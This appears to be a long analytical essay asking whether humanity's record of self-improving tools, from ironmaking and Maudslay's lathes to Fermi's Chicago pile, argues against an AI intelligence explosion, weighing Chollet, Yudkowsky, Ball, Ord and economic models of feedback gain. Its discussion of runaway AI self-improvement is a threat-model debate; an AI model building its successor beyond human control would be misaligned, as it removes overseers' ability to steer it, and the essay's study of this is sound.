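# Tools that build better tools: does humanity's long record of self-improvement count against an intelligence explosion?

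## The argument from loops that already exist

Technologies are often used to improve themselves. Iron Age metalsmiths used iron as one of the main inputs for making more iron and stronger iron alloys, so better metal improved later production. This is a feedback loop, a process whose output raises its own later rate of output. Similarly, railways carried the equipment and materials for laying more railways, and programmers write software with software. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who now works at OpenAI, brought these examples together in "Iron Makes Iron", a November 2026 essay in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional. He finds it easier to think of technologies that speed themselves up in this way than of technologies that don't.

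AI companies now also use their existing systems to write code, design experiments and produce training data for the next ones. Some researchers expect this loop to end in an intelligence explosion, meaning AI progress that keeps speeding up because each system builds its successor faster or better. Sceptics point out that people have long used iron to improve iron. If using a thing to improve itself were enough to cause an explosion, history should be full of explosions, and it seems not to be.

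### Good's claim

The phrase "intelligence explosion" comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. He argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines, and there would then "unquestionably" be an explosion that left human intelligence far behind. He called the first such machine the last invention that people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He declined to guess how later machines would work, since ultraintelligent machines would design all of them.

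Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. His premises imply that a machine can design a better machine, but not how much better the new one is or how long the design takes. Suppose each generation is 10% better at design than its parent, but the next improvement is always 20% harder to find. Each generation then takes about 9% longer to arrive than the one before, so the chain of self-designing machines keeps slowing down. To get an explosion, Good needs a further assumption about how much design ability increases with intelligence. The philosopher David Chalmers stated one in 2010, the proportionality thesis, which holds that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Cunningham (2026) quotes it in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a survey of the field's vocabulary from Good to the present. Much of the dispute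 since 1965 concerns whether something like Chalmers's thesis is true.

### Recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosion

Recursive self-improvement is the use of AI systems to help make better AI systems, and an intelligence explosion is one possible result. In some models of an explosion, growth reaches infinity in a finite time, but an explosion does not require this. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord describes a class of growth that is faster than exponential but remains finite at all times. AI progress of that kind would still be an explosion in every sense that matters to the people living through it.

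Writers use "recursive self-improvement" for very different amounts of machine involvement. Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham (2026) of METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, sorted some recent uses. Andrej Karpathy, Dwarkesh Patel and Elon Musk apply the term to any feedback from AI capabilities to AI development. Nathan Lambert reserves it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic reserve it for a system that designs and develops its own successor with full autonomy. Clark has also used the term more broadly. Cunningham quotes him describing a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, and a "prosaic" one, in which AI laboratories merely see a compounding gain in productivity.

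So two people can agree on every fact about an AI laboratory and still disagree on whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. Whitfill and Cunningham dropped the term for technical purposes and ask instead how strong the feedback is. *From Bounded Self-Refinement to Autonomous Research Loops* (2026), a survey of 1,250 technical papers on AI, finds that labels such as "self-refine" and "self-play" also cover quite different ambitions, and it sorts the work partly by how involved people remain. That seems the right practice, because a claim that AI is improving itself conveys little unless the writer also says how much of the work people still do.

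### The premises

The sceptical argument, reduced to its parts, runs as follows.

1. Most technologies help to improve themselves.
2. None of these loops exploded.
3. AI that improves AI is another loop of this kind.
4. So AI that improves AI should not be expected to explode either.

Several people have made this argument independently, or nearly so. In 2010 the technologist Ramez Naam pointed to companies such as Intel, which designs its chips on computers that contain its chips, and in 2025 Karpathy pointed to the smooth long-run curve of economic growth. Vinding's *When Machines Improve Machines* gives the most general version, in which the newest tools, together with the existing stock of tools, have always built the next ones. Human ingenuity is just one part of that system, though it has many roles. Vinding argues that even a millionfold increase in the number of agents writing software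 would soon run into hardware and energy limits, and that whether intelligence can explode would then depend on whether the whole economy can. He accepts that the growth rate of the world economy has risen rapidly in the past, which slightly weakens the claim that nothing ever exploded.

It is hard to dispute that most technologies feed back on themselves. The argument depends mainly on the words "of this kind", and how much the sceptic needs them to mean depends on which conclusion the sceptic wants to draw.

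A single feedback loop that failed to run away, such as iron, is enough to prove the modest conclusion that a loop does not guarantee an explosion. People often infer from "AI now helps to build AI" that "AI is about to run away", but the second claim does not follow from the first. Economists who model the question agree. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, show that whether AI progress speeds up depends on the product of the elasticities around each loop. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another, for example how much faster algorithms improve when AI systems become 1% more capable. A low elasticity at any step reduces the product, and a loop with a small product can continue indefinitely without accelerating progress.

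The strong conclusion, that AI will continue the old trend, requires the AI loop to resemble the old loops in whatever determines their strength. A common shape does not show this, because the product of elasticities in ironmaking places no limit on the product in AI research. On a rough calculation from existing data, Cunningham and colleagues find that the AI loop is not yet strong enough to sustain its own acceleration but appears to be strengthening. Whitfill and Cunningham add that they cannot rule out an extended and rapid acceleration. Naam also argues from measured strength in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?*, written sixteen years after his piece on companies. He estimates that the loop is five to ten times too weak to sustain itself, but allows that he could be wrong. Both calculations find the loop too weak at present, and neither depends on what happened with iron. A forecast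 that rests on precedent alone needs some other reason to think that AI will behave as iron did.

### Chollet's essay of 2017

François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, tried to supply that reason in his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an early and prominent proponent of the idea of an intelligence explosion, answered at length in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The reply quotes the essay passage by passage, and the quoted argument is more elaborate than the four premises above.

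Chollet argues against the idea of a "seed AI", a system slightly better than humans at general problem-solving that designs a better system, which designs a better one still, until human intelligence is far behind. He first objects to picturing intelligence as a brain in a jar, because he thinks intelligence is always specialized for a situation. An octopus is specialized for being an octopus, as a human is for being human, and children who grow up without human culture do not develop human abilities. On this view, improving only the brain would be like speeding up a factory's conveyor belt while leaving the other machines unchanged. As evidence, he cites people with very high IQs, who do not gain proportionally more power over the world. He concludes that our environment currently limits our intelligence.

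Chollet then argues that no individual could design an AI. Civilization does it, by which he means billions of brains together with books, computers, mathematics and the internet, working over a very long time. A superhuman AI would likewise be unable to build something greater than itself on its own. It would contribute to civilization as people do, and civilization would use its contribution to build the next AI. In his view, civilization is already a self-improving system, because our ability to solve problems lies mostly in these shared tools and the tools keep getting better. He argues that better brains will not change the character of that process any more than earlier technologies for extending the mind did.

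Then comes the record. Self-improving systems surround us, he writes. Better manufacturing robots make better manufacturing robots, a larger empire has greater means of conquest, and a richer investor has more to invest. Yet he calls the progress of civilization's problem-solving "measurably linear", adding about as much in one period as in the last. Physics, on his count, advanced about as far between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. He goes so far as to deny that any complex real-world system obeys the rule

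X(t + 1) = X(t) × a, with a greater than 1,

which is the rule for exponential growth: each period multiplies the quantity by the same factor. His explanation is that when one part of a system improves, other parts become bottlenecks, and opposing processes arise and push back. A brain with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them, for instance. He gave the same account in an interview, AI Podcast Clips' *François Chollet*, where he readily accepted that recursive self-improvement is real and that one can speed up any problem-solving process. What does not follow, he said, is an explosion, because no system exists in isolation.

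Chollet's denial of exponential growth is the weakest part of his argument. If a = 1.03, the rule describes an economy that grows by 3% a year, and Yudkowsky needs only a graph of world output to rebut him. Chollet's own example of an investor is another counterexample, since compound interest follows the same rule. The two men disagree less about science than their tone suggests. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been roughly linear, but he blames human bureaucracies, a fault he would not expect in a single unified AI. He offers no evidence for this, and Chollet's bottlenecks would also produce linear progress.

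In MIRI's reply, Yudkowsky also makes a more general complaint about the list of loops. He agrees that the world is full of self-improving things if the term covers any process with positive feedback, but a nuclear weapon is then one of them. Its neutrons release more neutrons, and the explosion is over before a human nerve can fire. He thinks the comparison with slower loops commits a fallacy he calls "precedented, therefore harmless". His example is that hydrogen bombs and supernovae both fuse light elements, but nobody could manage a supernova with the rules for storing bombs. The complaint is fair to the list but less fair to Chollet's essay as a whole, because Chollet also gives a mechanism, which can carry over from an old case to a new one in a way that mere resemblance cannot.

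Whether this argument carries over to AI depends on how much bottlenecks limit progress. Yudkowsky answers that intelligent agents look for ways around bottlenecks and often find them, which is why the world economy did not stop when it might have run out of wheat in 1200. Chollet's conclusion requires that human thinking was never a serious bottleneck in the design of AI, and he says as much. Yudkowsky calls that a startling assertion. He imagines AI researchers whose brains run a thousand times faster while their computers do not, and guesses that progress might speed up by a factor of fifty. Even if that guess is wrong, it is very hard to believe that progress would not speed up at all, which is roughly what Chollet's claim implies. The bottlenecks he describes would plausibly reduce any speed-up a great deal, but his essay does not show that they would eliminate it.

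### Ball's weak and strong recursion

Ball also starts from the old loops, but unlike Chollet, he distinguishes weak recursion from strong. In weak recursion, a technology is a key input to better versions of itself. Iron, railways and software all show it, and Ball calls it the historical norm. In strong recursion, a technology plans and carries out the development of its successor by itself. Ball writes that, as far as anyone knows, this has never happened. He considers the human brain as a possible exception but rejects it because, although each generation passes on a larger stock of knowledge, parents do not design better brains for their children.

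A METR report of 5 November 2026 on research at Anthropic prompted the essay. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving since October 2025 at an estimated 1.9 times the earlier rate, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Human researchers remained in control and used the models largely as research assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. Ball notes that METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, and he suspects that the people specifying them are very often human researchers, working towards objectives that human managers chose. He therefore reads the report as good evidence of weak recursion on a large and quickly growing scale, but almost no evidence of strong recursion.

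Weak recursion can still be fast. Ball regards it as one of the most powerful forces in the history of technology, and he thinks that in AI it could bring faster gains over the next year or so than any so far, with serious risks. His purpose is partly political, since he wants to prevent bans on using AI to improve AI while supporting laws that keep people in actual control of AI companies. He also works for a company with a stake in the outcome, though he writes in a personal capacity. His political aims and his employer are reasons to check his reading of the METR report, but they don't weaken the distinction.

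The distinction changes what we can infer from the old loops. Chollet treats a superhuman AI as one more tool in a loop that has been running for millennia, so for him the record covers it. On Hyperdimensional's terms, the record covers AI research only as long as people do the planning. Ball writes that strong recursion would be "a genuinely new thing under the sun". If so, it has no track record of either fizzling out or exploding. Someone who accepts his pair of terms can use the example of iron to argue about the AI research of 2026, but needs a further argument to predict what follows if an AI builds its successor alone. Ball's historical examples also offer little help with cases that fit neither description well, such as a laboratory where people choose the goals and AI systems do everything else.

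Proponents of an intelligence explosion reply that people did the designing in every loop on the list, and the loops could barely speed them up. In their view, the record therefore shows only how loops behave when they depend on slow human work. They argue that an AI that builds its successor would improve "the intelligence that does the improving", a phrase Vinding quotes from Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, and that the loop could behave quite differently once people no longer set the pace.

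## When a feedback loop fades, grows steadily or runs away

A feedback loop's behaviour depends mostly on its gain and its generation time. Gain is the size of the next round's improvement divided by the size of this round's. Generation time is how long one round takes. Self-improving things can have almost any combination of the two, so we can predict very little about something just from knowing that it improves itself.

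### Gain

Suppose a team of programmers improves its tools by one unit. The better tools lead to a further improvement of half a unit, that one leads to a quarter, and so on. The total, 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ..., approaches 2 but never passes it. The gain, f, is the size of each improvement relative to the one before, here 0.5. For any gain below 1, the total is 1/(1 − f) times the first improvement. A gain of 0.5 gives 2, a gain of 0.9 gives 10, and a gain of 0.99 gives 100.

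A loop with a gain below 1 can still be useful, because it multiplies each improvement people make from outside before it fades. It could operate like this for centuries, with tools visibly making better tools, and never come close to running away. With a gain of exactly 1, each round adds as much as the one before, so progress continues at a steady rate per round. With a gain above 1, each round adds more than the last. At a gain of 1.1, for example, the eighth improvement is about twice the size of the first.

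The gain depends on the units. A loop that adds ten points every round has a gain of 1 measured in points. A loop that adds 10% every round grows exponentially, with a gain of 1.1 measured in points but 1 measured in percentages. Much of the confusion about whether progress is "linear" or "exponential" comes from this difference in units.

### The growth exponent

Rounds alone leave out the clock. Most models of AI progress therefore replace the rounds with a smooth equation:

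dA/dt = kA^p

Here A is the level of the technology, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, k sets the overall pace, and p, the growth exponent, sets how strongly the current level affects that speed. If p is 0, the level has no effect and growth is linear. If p is 1, growth is exponential. Economists who model research calculate p from other quantities, mainly how much research output rises when more researchers work at the same time and how fast ideas get harder to find.

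The value of p determines whether successive doublings of A speed up or slow down. When A doubles, the speed of improvement rises by a factor of 2^p, but the next doubling requires twice as much improvement, so it takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before. With p = 0.8 that factor is about 1.15, so each doubling is slower than the last. With p = 1.2 it is about 0.87, so each doubling is faster, and the waiting times form the same kind of shrinking series as the improvements in the last example. They add up to 1/(1 − 0.87), or about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling. Infinitely many doublings fit into that finite time, so A grows without limit as it runs out, which is called hyperbolic growth.

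If the first doubling takes a year, the arithmetic comes out like this:

| p | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time to grow a thousandfold (10 doublings) | Time to grow a millionfold (20 doublings) | Time to the vertical line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 20 years | 101 years | none |
| 1 | 1 | 10 years | 20 years | none |
| 1.01 | 0.993 | 9.7 years | 18.7 years | 145 years |
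| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 years | 7.2 years | 7.7 years |

The loop with p = 0.8 grows without limit, unlike a loop whose gain stays at 0.5, and reaches a millionfold improvement in about a century. The loop with p = 1.01 runs away in theory, but after a millionfold improvement it is little more than a year ahead of an ordinary exponential.

These middle cases count against a claim Yudkowsky made in 2008. According to a summary of his post *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a process that is good at developing other processes should either "flatline, or FOOM" when it is applied to itself, and anything like human-scale progress is extremely unlikely. Although p will almost certainly not be exactly 1, a loop with p slightly above or below 1 looks steady for a long time, and nothing in the equation makes values near 1 rare.

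### Felten's logarithm

The computer scientist Edward Felten described a much weaker loop in an early 2018 post for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. He supposed that a machine improves itself at a rate proportional to the logarithm of its intelligence, so each improvement speeds up the next, but only slightly. If a machine with an intelligence of 2 improves by one unit a year, a machine with an intelligence of 1,000 improves by about ten units a year, and one with an intelligence of a million by about twenty. If p were 1, the last machine would improve by 500,000 units a year. On Felten's rule, intelligence at time T grows like T log T, which he calls "barely more than linear".

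Felten took the idea from chess. Since the 1980s, chess programs' ratings on the Elo scale, the standard measure of playing strength, have climbed in nearly a straight line, although computing power and algorithms both improved exponentially. If designing machines is like playing chess, exponentially better designers would produce only steady improvement. Felten writes that we can't know whether the two are alike, but he finds it very plausible and puts the burden of proof on those who predict an explosion.

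The chess evidence depends heavily on the Elo scale. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord points out that an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure, which gives the odds that one player beats another. A player 100 points ahead wins 64% of the time, at odds of about 1.8 to 1, and every further 100 points multiplies the odds by 1.8 again. So linear growth in Elo is exponential growth in odds, and Ord thinks it is unclear which measure describes chess better.

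The same change of scale works on Felten's equation. If his measure of intelligence is the logarithm of some other quantity, as an Elo rating is, then growth barely faster than linear on his scale is barely faster than exponential in that quantity. Neither curve reaches infinity in a finite time. Felten's machine is another that improves itself without exploding, but it is weak evidence about AI research because it rests on one game and one choice of scale.

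### Generation time

Felten also rules out growth faster than exponential, on the grounds that the growth rate cannot literally become infinite. In the equation dA/dt = kA^p, growth faster than exponential (p above 1) does become infinite in a finite time. But Ord shows that if we model improvement as a series of separate rounds, growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite.

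The smooth equation assumes that each tiny gain starts helping with the next one instantly. Real loops have a delay. An AI company has to design, train and test a model before the model can help with its successor. Ord therefore goes back to rounds and gives each one a length of time.

If each round of a feedback loop takes at least some minimum time, such as a month, the loop can complete only a finite number of rounds before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so the total on that date is also finite. The growth curve can therefore never reach a vertical line, where the total would become infinite at a finite date.

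A loop that runs in rounds can still grow faster than exponentially. If each round adds the square of the current level, a loop that starts at 1 goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then about 3.3 million after five rounds, which is two and a half years if a round takes six months. The matching continuous equation, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity after the length of a single round, when the loop with rounds has only reached 2. This is because the equation lets each gain speed up growth immediately, before the round is finished.

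The loop produces a vertical line if its rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many fit into a finite time, and its improvements add up without limit. Ord proves that both conditions are necessary and together sufficient, so doing extremely well on one cannot make up for missing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, there is no vertical line even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, adding just 1/n to A each time is enough. Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, in which each doubling of computer speed halves the wait for the next, meets both conditions.

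Ord thinks it highly unlikely that anyone can bring generation times in AI research arbitrarily close to zero. Some loops take only seconds, as when an AI agent rewrites the software around its own model. But this changes only a small part of what makes a system good at research, so he expects the gains to run out quickly while the model stays the same. Improving the methods for the main training run takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing machines would take decades.

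He sketches a plausible course of events on this basis. People set the pace at first. AI then does more of the work and shortens the rounds, so growth accelerates. When the rounds reach their minimum length, growth settles into a new, much faster exponential, then flattens as the technology nears some limit. The sketch assumes that each round improves AI by the same percentage, which nobody has shown. Ord also warns against taking comfort from the fact that the curve never becomes vertical. If AI made research ten times faster without changing the shape of the curve, every year would bring a decade of progress.

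His result also makes explosions harder to detect. If monthly growth goes from 10% to 20% to 30% and keeps rising by ten points a month, the curve never becomes vertical, even though its early part looks like the start of a hyperbola. Whether a curve becomes vertical depends on all the later rounds, so no measurement over a limited period can settle it. Ord still treats a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for a runaway loop, and one below 1 as some evidence against it.

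Some measures can reach infinity even if little else has improved. An AI system that stops making mistakes on a fixed set of tasks has an infinite average time between failures, but it may be no better than before at anything else.

### The Chicago pile

On 2 December 1942 a group led by the physicist Enrico Fermi started the first self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, in a pile of graphite and uranium that they had built in layers in a squash court at the University of Chicago. When a uranium atom splits, it releases neutrons, and some of these split other atoms, which release more neutrons. The gain of this loop is the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. Fermi's group could measure the effects of k.

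During construction k was below 1 and the pile was a fading loop. Uranium emits a few neutrons on its own, and the pile multiplied them by a limited amount, roughly 1/(1 − k). Fermi's *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (1952) lists how the neutron activity at the centre rose as the group added layers. A standard detector foil gave 42 counts a minute at 15 layers, 1,940 at 47 and 12,400 at 54. The trend pointed to an infinite value at about the 56th layer, where k would reach 1. The group built 57 layers and kept strips of cadmium, which absorbs neutrons, inside the pile until they were ready. With all the cadmium out, k was about 1.0006. The U.S. government's official account of the bomb project, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, gives the same figure.

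At a gain of 1.0006, the number of neutrons takes about 1,155 generations to double. Most neutrons complete a generation in a tiny fraction of a second, yet Fermi reports that the number in the pile took about a minute to double. It took that long because about 0.6% of the neutrons are released later, when fragments of the split atoms decay. The rest, called "prompt" neutrons, come out at the moment the atom splits. If the delayed neutrons arrive roughly ten seconds late, they raise the average generation time to about 0.06 seconds, and 1,155 generations take a little over a minute.

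Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, makes the same point in terms of gain. The pile's k was 0.9946 counting only prompt neutrons, so the reaction would have died away without the delayed ones. It could grow only at the pace of the delayed neutrons, which made the pile easy to control. Fermi found that with a control rod one centimetre from the critical position, the reaction's characteristic time was about four hours.

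By contrast, a reactor that can sustain itself on prompt neutrons alone has a doubling time of a small fraction of a second, according to a wartime Los Alamos report, *Controlled Production of an Explosive Nuclear Chain Reaction*, which calls the reaction explosive. Yudkowsky gives a doubling time of a tenth of a second for a pile with a k of 1.0006 on prompt neutrons.

He had first used the pile in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (2008), a post in his long debate with the economist Robin Hanson about how suddenly AI might take off. He argued that a perfectly regular cycle can still produce a sharp break. Anyone who expected 57 layers to behave much like 56 would have been badly wrong, because a k of 0.9994 and a k of 1.0006 lead to opposite results.

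The post's figures for k and the layers match Fermi's report, but its doubling time of two minutes does not. The most likely explanation is that the post mistook the "relaxation time" of about two minutes, which Fermi also gives, for the doubling time. Physicists normally use "relaxation time" for the time it takes to grow by a factor of about 2.7, which would make the doubling time nearer a minute and a half.

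The interpretation is shakier. The pile crossed k = 1 gently, because the doubling time just above 1 is extremely long and shortens only gradually as k rises. The violent change comes at a k of about 1.006, where prompt neutrons can keep the reaction going by themselves. The 2008 post mentions that some neutrons are late but doesn't use them in its explanation, whereas the 2013 paper treats them as central. Yudkowsky's warning that a careless builder could have caused a disaster still holds, because Fermi estimated that the same materials in a pile of unlimited size would have had a k of about 1.054. Anyone who kept adding bricks would eventually have gone past 1.006.

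In the 2013 paper, Yudkowsky uses the pile to describe three scenarios for AI. A k below 1 gives an "intelligence fizzle", and a k slightly above 1 gives a slow "combustion", like the growth of the world economy. An explosion needs a k well above 1 from fast feedback alone, which for an AI would mean improvements it could make without waiting for new chip factories. Yudkowsky says in a footnote that he does not intend this as an argument by analogy.

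He had already admitted in 2008 that the comparison was inexact, because neutrons do the same thing every time while each software improvement has to be a new one. A commenter named Tyrrell made a sharper objection under that post, that Hanson would not have disputed anything in the story and that Fermi had a precise model behind his prediction. This seems right. Nobody has anything for AI research as good as Fermi's table of layers.

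### "Precedented, therefore harmless"

The Chicago pile helps explain the objections Yudkowsky made to Chollet in 2017. A fission weapon runs on the same feedback loop as the pile, but Yudkowsky puts its k on prompt neutrons at perhaps 2.3. Its neutrons more than double in one generation, while the pile's took over a thousand generations to double. Someone who had studied only piles like Fermi's could have recorded many chain reactions without seeing an explosion, and that record would have been no guide to how a bomb would behave.

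MIRI's reply is right that Chollet's list of self-improving systems amounts to "any positive feedback loop whatsoever". That category includes an investor's savings, a reactor and a bomb, so we can't predict how another system in it will behave without knowing the system's gain and generation time.

The charge of reasoning "precedented, therefore harmless" is a weaker objection. It works for hydrogen bombs and supernovae because physicists know how much the two differ. The two sides disagree about how much ironmaking and AI research differ, so calling the comparison a fallacy assumes one side's answer. If researchers measured the gain of AI research and found it as low as that of older loops, with no sign of a rise, the older loops would be quite a good guide to AI research.

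Yudkowsky does not claim to have shown otherwise, and writes that his reply judges only Chollet's arguments and does not try to make the whole case for an intelligence explosion. His positive argument is about speed. He compares the neutrons in a weapon to the information moving through the transistors of a self-improving AI. But transistor speed accounts for only a small part of the generation time, since a round of AI research also includes experiments and training runs, and it does not directly affect the gain. With a gain of 0.5, a faster loop still levels off at twice its first step, but gets there sooner.

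He is more convincing when he criticizes a related fallacy, "bounded, therefore harmless". A supernova's heat is finite but still destructive. Ord's floor on generation time may likewise rule out infinite growth and still allow growth too fast for anyone to keep up with.

Yudkowsky had also proposed a way to find out how strong a loop is. In *Sustained Strong Recursion* (2008), he answered a reader who kept insisting that chip design was already recursive because chip engineers use computers. He asked how much later the next generation of chips would arrive if Intel's engineers had to work with computers from 1998, and how much sooner if they had computers from 2018, sealed so that no knowledge leaked out of them. The size of the change would measure the feedback, however one defines "recursive". He wrote that he couldn't answer because he didn't work at Intel.

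## Machine tools that make machine tools

Yudkowsky asked Intel how much later its next chips would arrive if its engineers had only old computers. The same question applies to lathes, which spin a piece of metal against a cutter. Lathes are machine tools, meaning powered machines that cut metal to shape. They make the screws and spindles of new lathes, which is an unusually direct feedback loop.

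Machine tools help people make machine tools that cut more accurately or faster, and they also help people make more of them. Both feedback loops needed people, because somebody had to find and remove errors to make the machines better, and somebody had to operate the additional machines.

### Why copying is not enough

A screw-cutting lathe has a long screw, the lead screw, which drives the cutter along the turning workpiece. If the lead screw's threads are spaced too widely by one part in a thousand, the new screw has the same fault. According to *Screw-Thread Cutting by the Master-Screw Method since 1480*, the lathe of the London engineer Henry Maudslay could pass on only the accuracy that its makers had built into it.

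In practice, a copied machine tool is usually less accurate than its original, because wear and loose joints add errors. If each generation of lathes adds two micrometres (thousandths of a millimetre) to its parent's error, a line that starts with an error of ten micrometres reaches twenty after five generations. Machine tools nonetheless improved because toolmakers found ways to remove errors between generations.

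### Three plates

Many machine parts slide along flat surfaces, so flatness comes before most other kinds of accuracy. Joseph Whitworth worked for Maudslay before setting up as a toolmaker in Manchester in 1833. Grace's Guide's *Joseph Whitworth* reproduces his account of how to make a plate flat. He coated one iron plate thinly with colouring and rubbed a second plate over it. The colour marked the high spots, which he scraped away, and he repeated this until the two plates matched. But two matching plates may not be flat, since one can bulge into the other's hollow, so he fitted a third plate to both.

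Algebra shows why three plates are enough. Let a, b and c be the heights of the bulge in the middle of plates A, B and C, with a hollow counted as negative. Two plates fit when their bulges add up to zero. If A fits B and B fits C, then a and c both equal −b, so A and C have the same shape. If A also fits C, then a + c = 0, so a and c must both be zero, and b must be too. With only two plates, a + b = 0 is true whenever a bulge in one matches an equal hollow in the other, so they can fit without being flat.

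*Turning and Mechanical Manipulation*, an 1840s workshop manual by the London toolmaker Charles Holtzapffel, gives the procedure for straight-edges, which are easier to make than plates. Suppose straight-edge A bulges by 5 and straight-edge B by 3.

1. Take 4 off the middle of each, so that A is at 1 and B at −1. They now fit.
2. Fit C to A, which puts C at −1.
3. Put B and C together. Both are hollow, so light shows between them in the middle. Take 1 off the ends of each, and both are straight.
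4. Fit A to either of them.

Real fits are imperfect, so Holtzapffel expected to repeat the routine several times, and more often for plates. None of the three pieces started out straight, and the file or scraper didn't need to be as accurate as the result. It only had to remove a little metal from the right place, and comparing the pieces showed where that was.

The method can still fail if the three plates are identical, each high at two opposite corners and low at the other two. Turning one face down on another swaps its left and right corners, so high meets low and every pair fits. *Whitworth's Method of Generating Accurate Surfaces*, a note for people who build their own machines, demonstrates this saddle-shaped error with three sheets of paper. Giving one plate a quarter turn exposes the error, because high corners then meet high corners.

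Earlier makers ground their plates against each other with abrasive powder, which makes errors larger. According to *Finishing Of Surface Plates*, grinding two plates together generally leaves the upper one convex and the lower one concave, because the lower one carries the weight. Whitworth switched from grinding to scraping, though he probably did not invent the true plane. An 1887 obituary in a Grace's Guide article acknowledges that others had proposed all his notable productions before him.

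Once a workshop had a good plate, copying it was much easier than starting again with three. Holtzapffel therefore advised keeping one of the three aside and using it only to make or correct others. This partly answers Yudkowsky's question for machine tools. A workshop that lost its good plates would have needed a great deal of labour to replace them, but owning them did not make the next plates any flatter. The workshop had to go back to comparing three plates to get flatter ones.

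### Maudslay's lead screws

Holtzapffel describes several ways Maudslay tried to reduce errors in screws. He reversed the lead screw end for end and used different parts of it in turn, so that its faults did not always fall in the same place. He also joined two lead screws with a bar whose middle moved the cutter, so the cutter followed the average of the two. When two screws have unrelated errors, their average is usually more accurate than either.

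In this way he made a brass screw about seven feet long that was less than a sixteenth of an inch out. Holtzapffel put the remaining error at perhaps one part in two thousand. To correct that with gears, Maudslay would have needed wheels with 2,000 and 1,999 teeth. Instead, he mounted the cutter on the short arm of a bent lever and let the long arm, ten times the length, follow a straight bar. Setting the bar one inch out of parallel with the cutter's path over the whole length shifted the cutter by a tenth of an inch, so five eighths of an inch was enough to remove an error of a sixteenth. The lever also reduced the effect of the bar's own faults tenfold. A fairly crude part could therefore correct a much finer one, although a straight bar removes only errors spread evenly along the screw.

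Finding the uneven errors took better measurement. Maudslay and his friend Barton each made a 15-inch screw, using different methods. The screws matched along their whole length, and both men considered them perfect. In 1810 the instrument maker Edward Troughton used a pair of microscopes to compare groups of 20, 50 or 100 threads from different parts of the screws, and found errors of every kind. Both men went back to work and eventually succeeded.

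Whitworth later built a measuring machine in which, according to the website Research Press, one division on a wheel moved a flat steel face by a millionth of an inch. That was the smallest movement the machine could register, and machined parts were far less accurate. But a toolmaker who can measure more finely than he can cut can tell what to correct next. Correction remained a separate job for a long time. The Science Museum Group's *Lead screw correcting lathe and accessories by Armstrong Whitworth and Co* describes a machine built for it in 1904.

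### How fast the tools improved

In 1776 the manufacturer Matthew Boulton reported that a 50-inch steam-engine cylinder bored by the ironmaster John Wilkinson was accurate to within the thickness of an old shilling, about a millimetre. The best-known later series is a 1983 chart by the Japanese engineer Norio Taniguchi. He plotted the accuracy machining could attain through the twentieth century, and projected that by 2000 ordinary machining would reach about one micrometre and the most precise work about one nanometre.

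If ordinary machining did reach that accuracy on schedule, accuracy improved a thousandfold in 224 years. That is ten doublings of about 22 years each, or roughly 3% a year. Taniguchi's figure for the most precise work gives a doubling every 11 years, but comparing a small optical part with a cylinder four feet across is hardly fair. Neither rate suggests that the feedback faded or ran away. The rates also don't measure how strong the feedback was, because toolmakers working steadily with little help from their own earlier tools could also have produced smooth exponential improvement.

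Cutting speeds rose more abruptly. Around 1900, a plain carbon steel tool could cut mild steel at roughly 10 metres a minute before the heat softened its edge. High-speed steel, which Frederick Taylor and Maunsel White developed in the United States at about that time, allowed about 30. Tungsten carbide, which the German company Krupp began selling in the late 1920s, allowed 100 or more. These round textbook figures suggest a tenfold rise in about thirty years. The jumps came from metallurgy and chemistry and owed little to better lathes. Existing lathes were often too weak for the new cutters, so lathe makers had to redesign them.

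### Rosenberg's pool of knowledge

Some of the best ideas for machine tools also came from their customers. The economic historian Nathan Rosenberg (1963), in *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, traced how American toolmakers carried solutions from one trade to the next. Until about 1840 most machinery makers built many kinds of machines for nearby buyers, because heavy machines were expensive to move. After railways made transport cheaper, specialists appeared who sold similar machines to very different industries. Rosenberg saw that guns, sewing machines and bicycles have little in common as products, but that making them involves the same tasks, such as turning, milling and grinding metal. He called this technological convergence.

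The milling machine, which cuts with a rotating toothed wheel, developed largely in gun factories. By 1880, milling machines made up between a quarter and nearly a third of the machines in some of these factories. The first American "Columbia" bicycles were made in a corner of a sewing-machine factory in Hartford in 1878. Bicycles needed ball bearings, whose hardened steel balls must be almost exactly round and equal in size, and only grinding could produce them. Lathes built for bicycle wheel hubs were then used on locomotive crankpins. Many bicycle makers moved on to cars, and after 1900 the car industry bought 25 to 30% of all machine tools.

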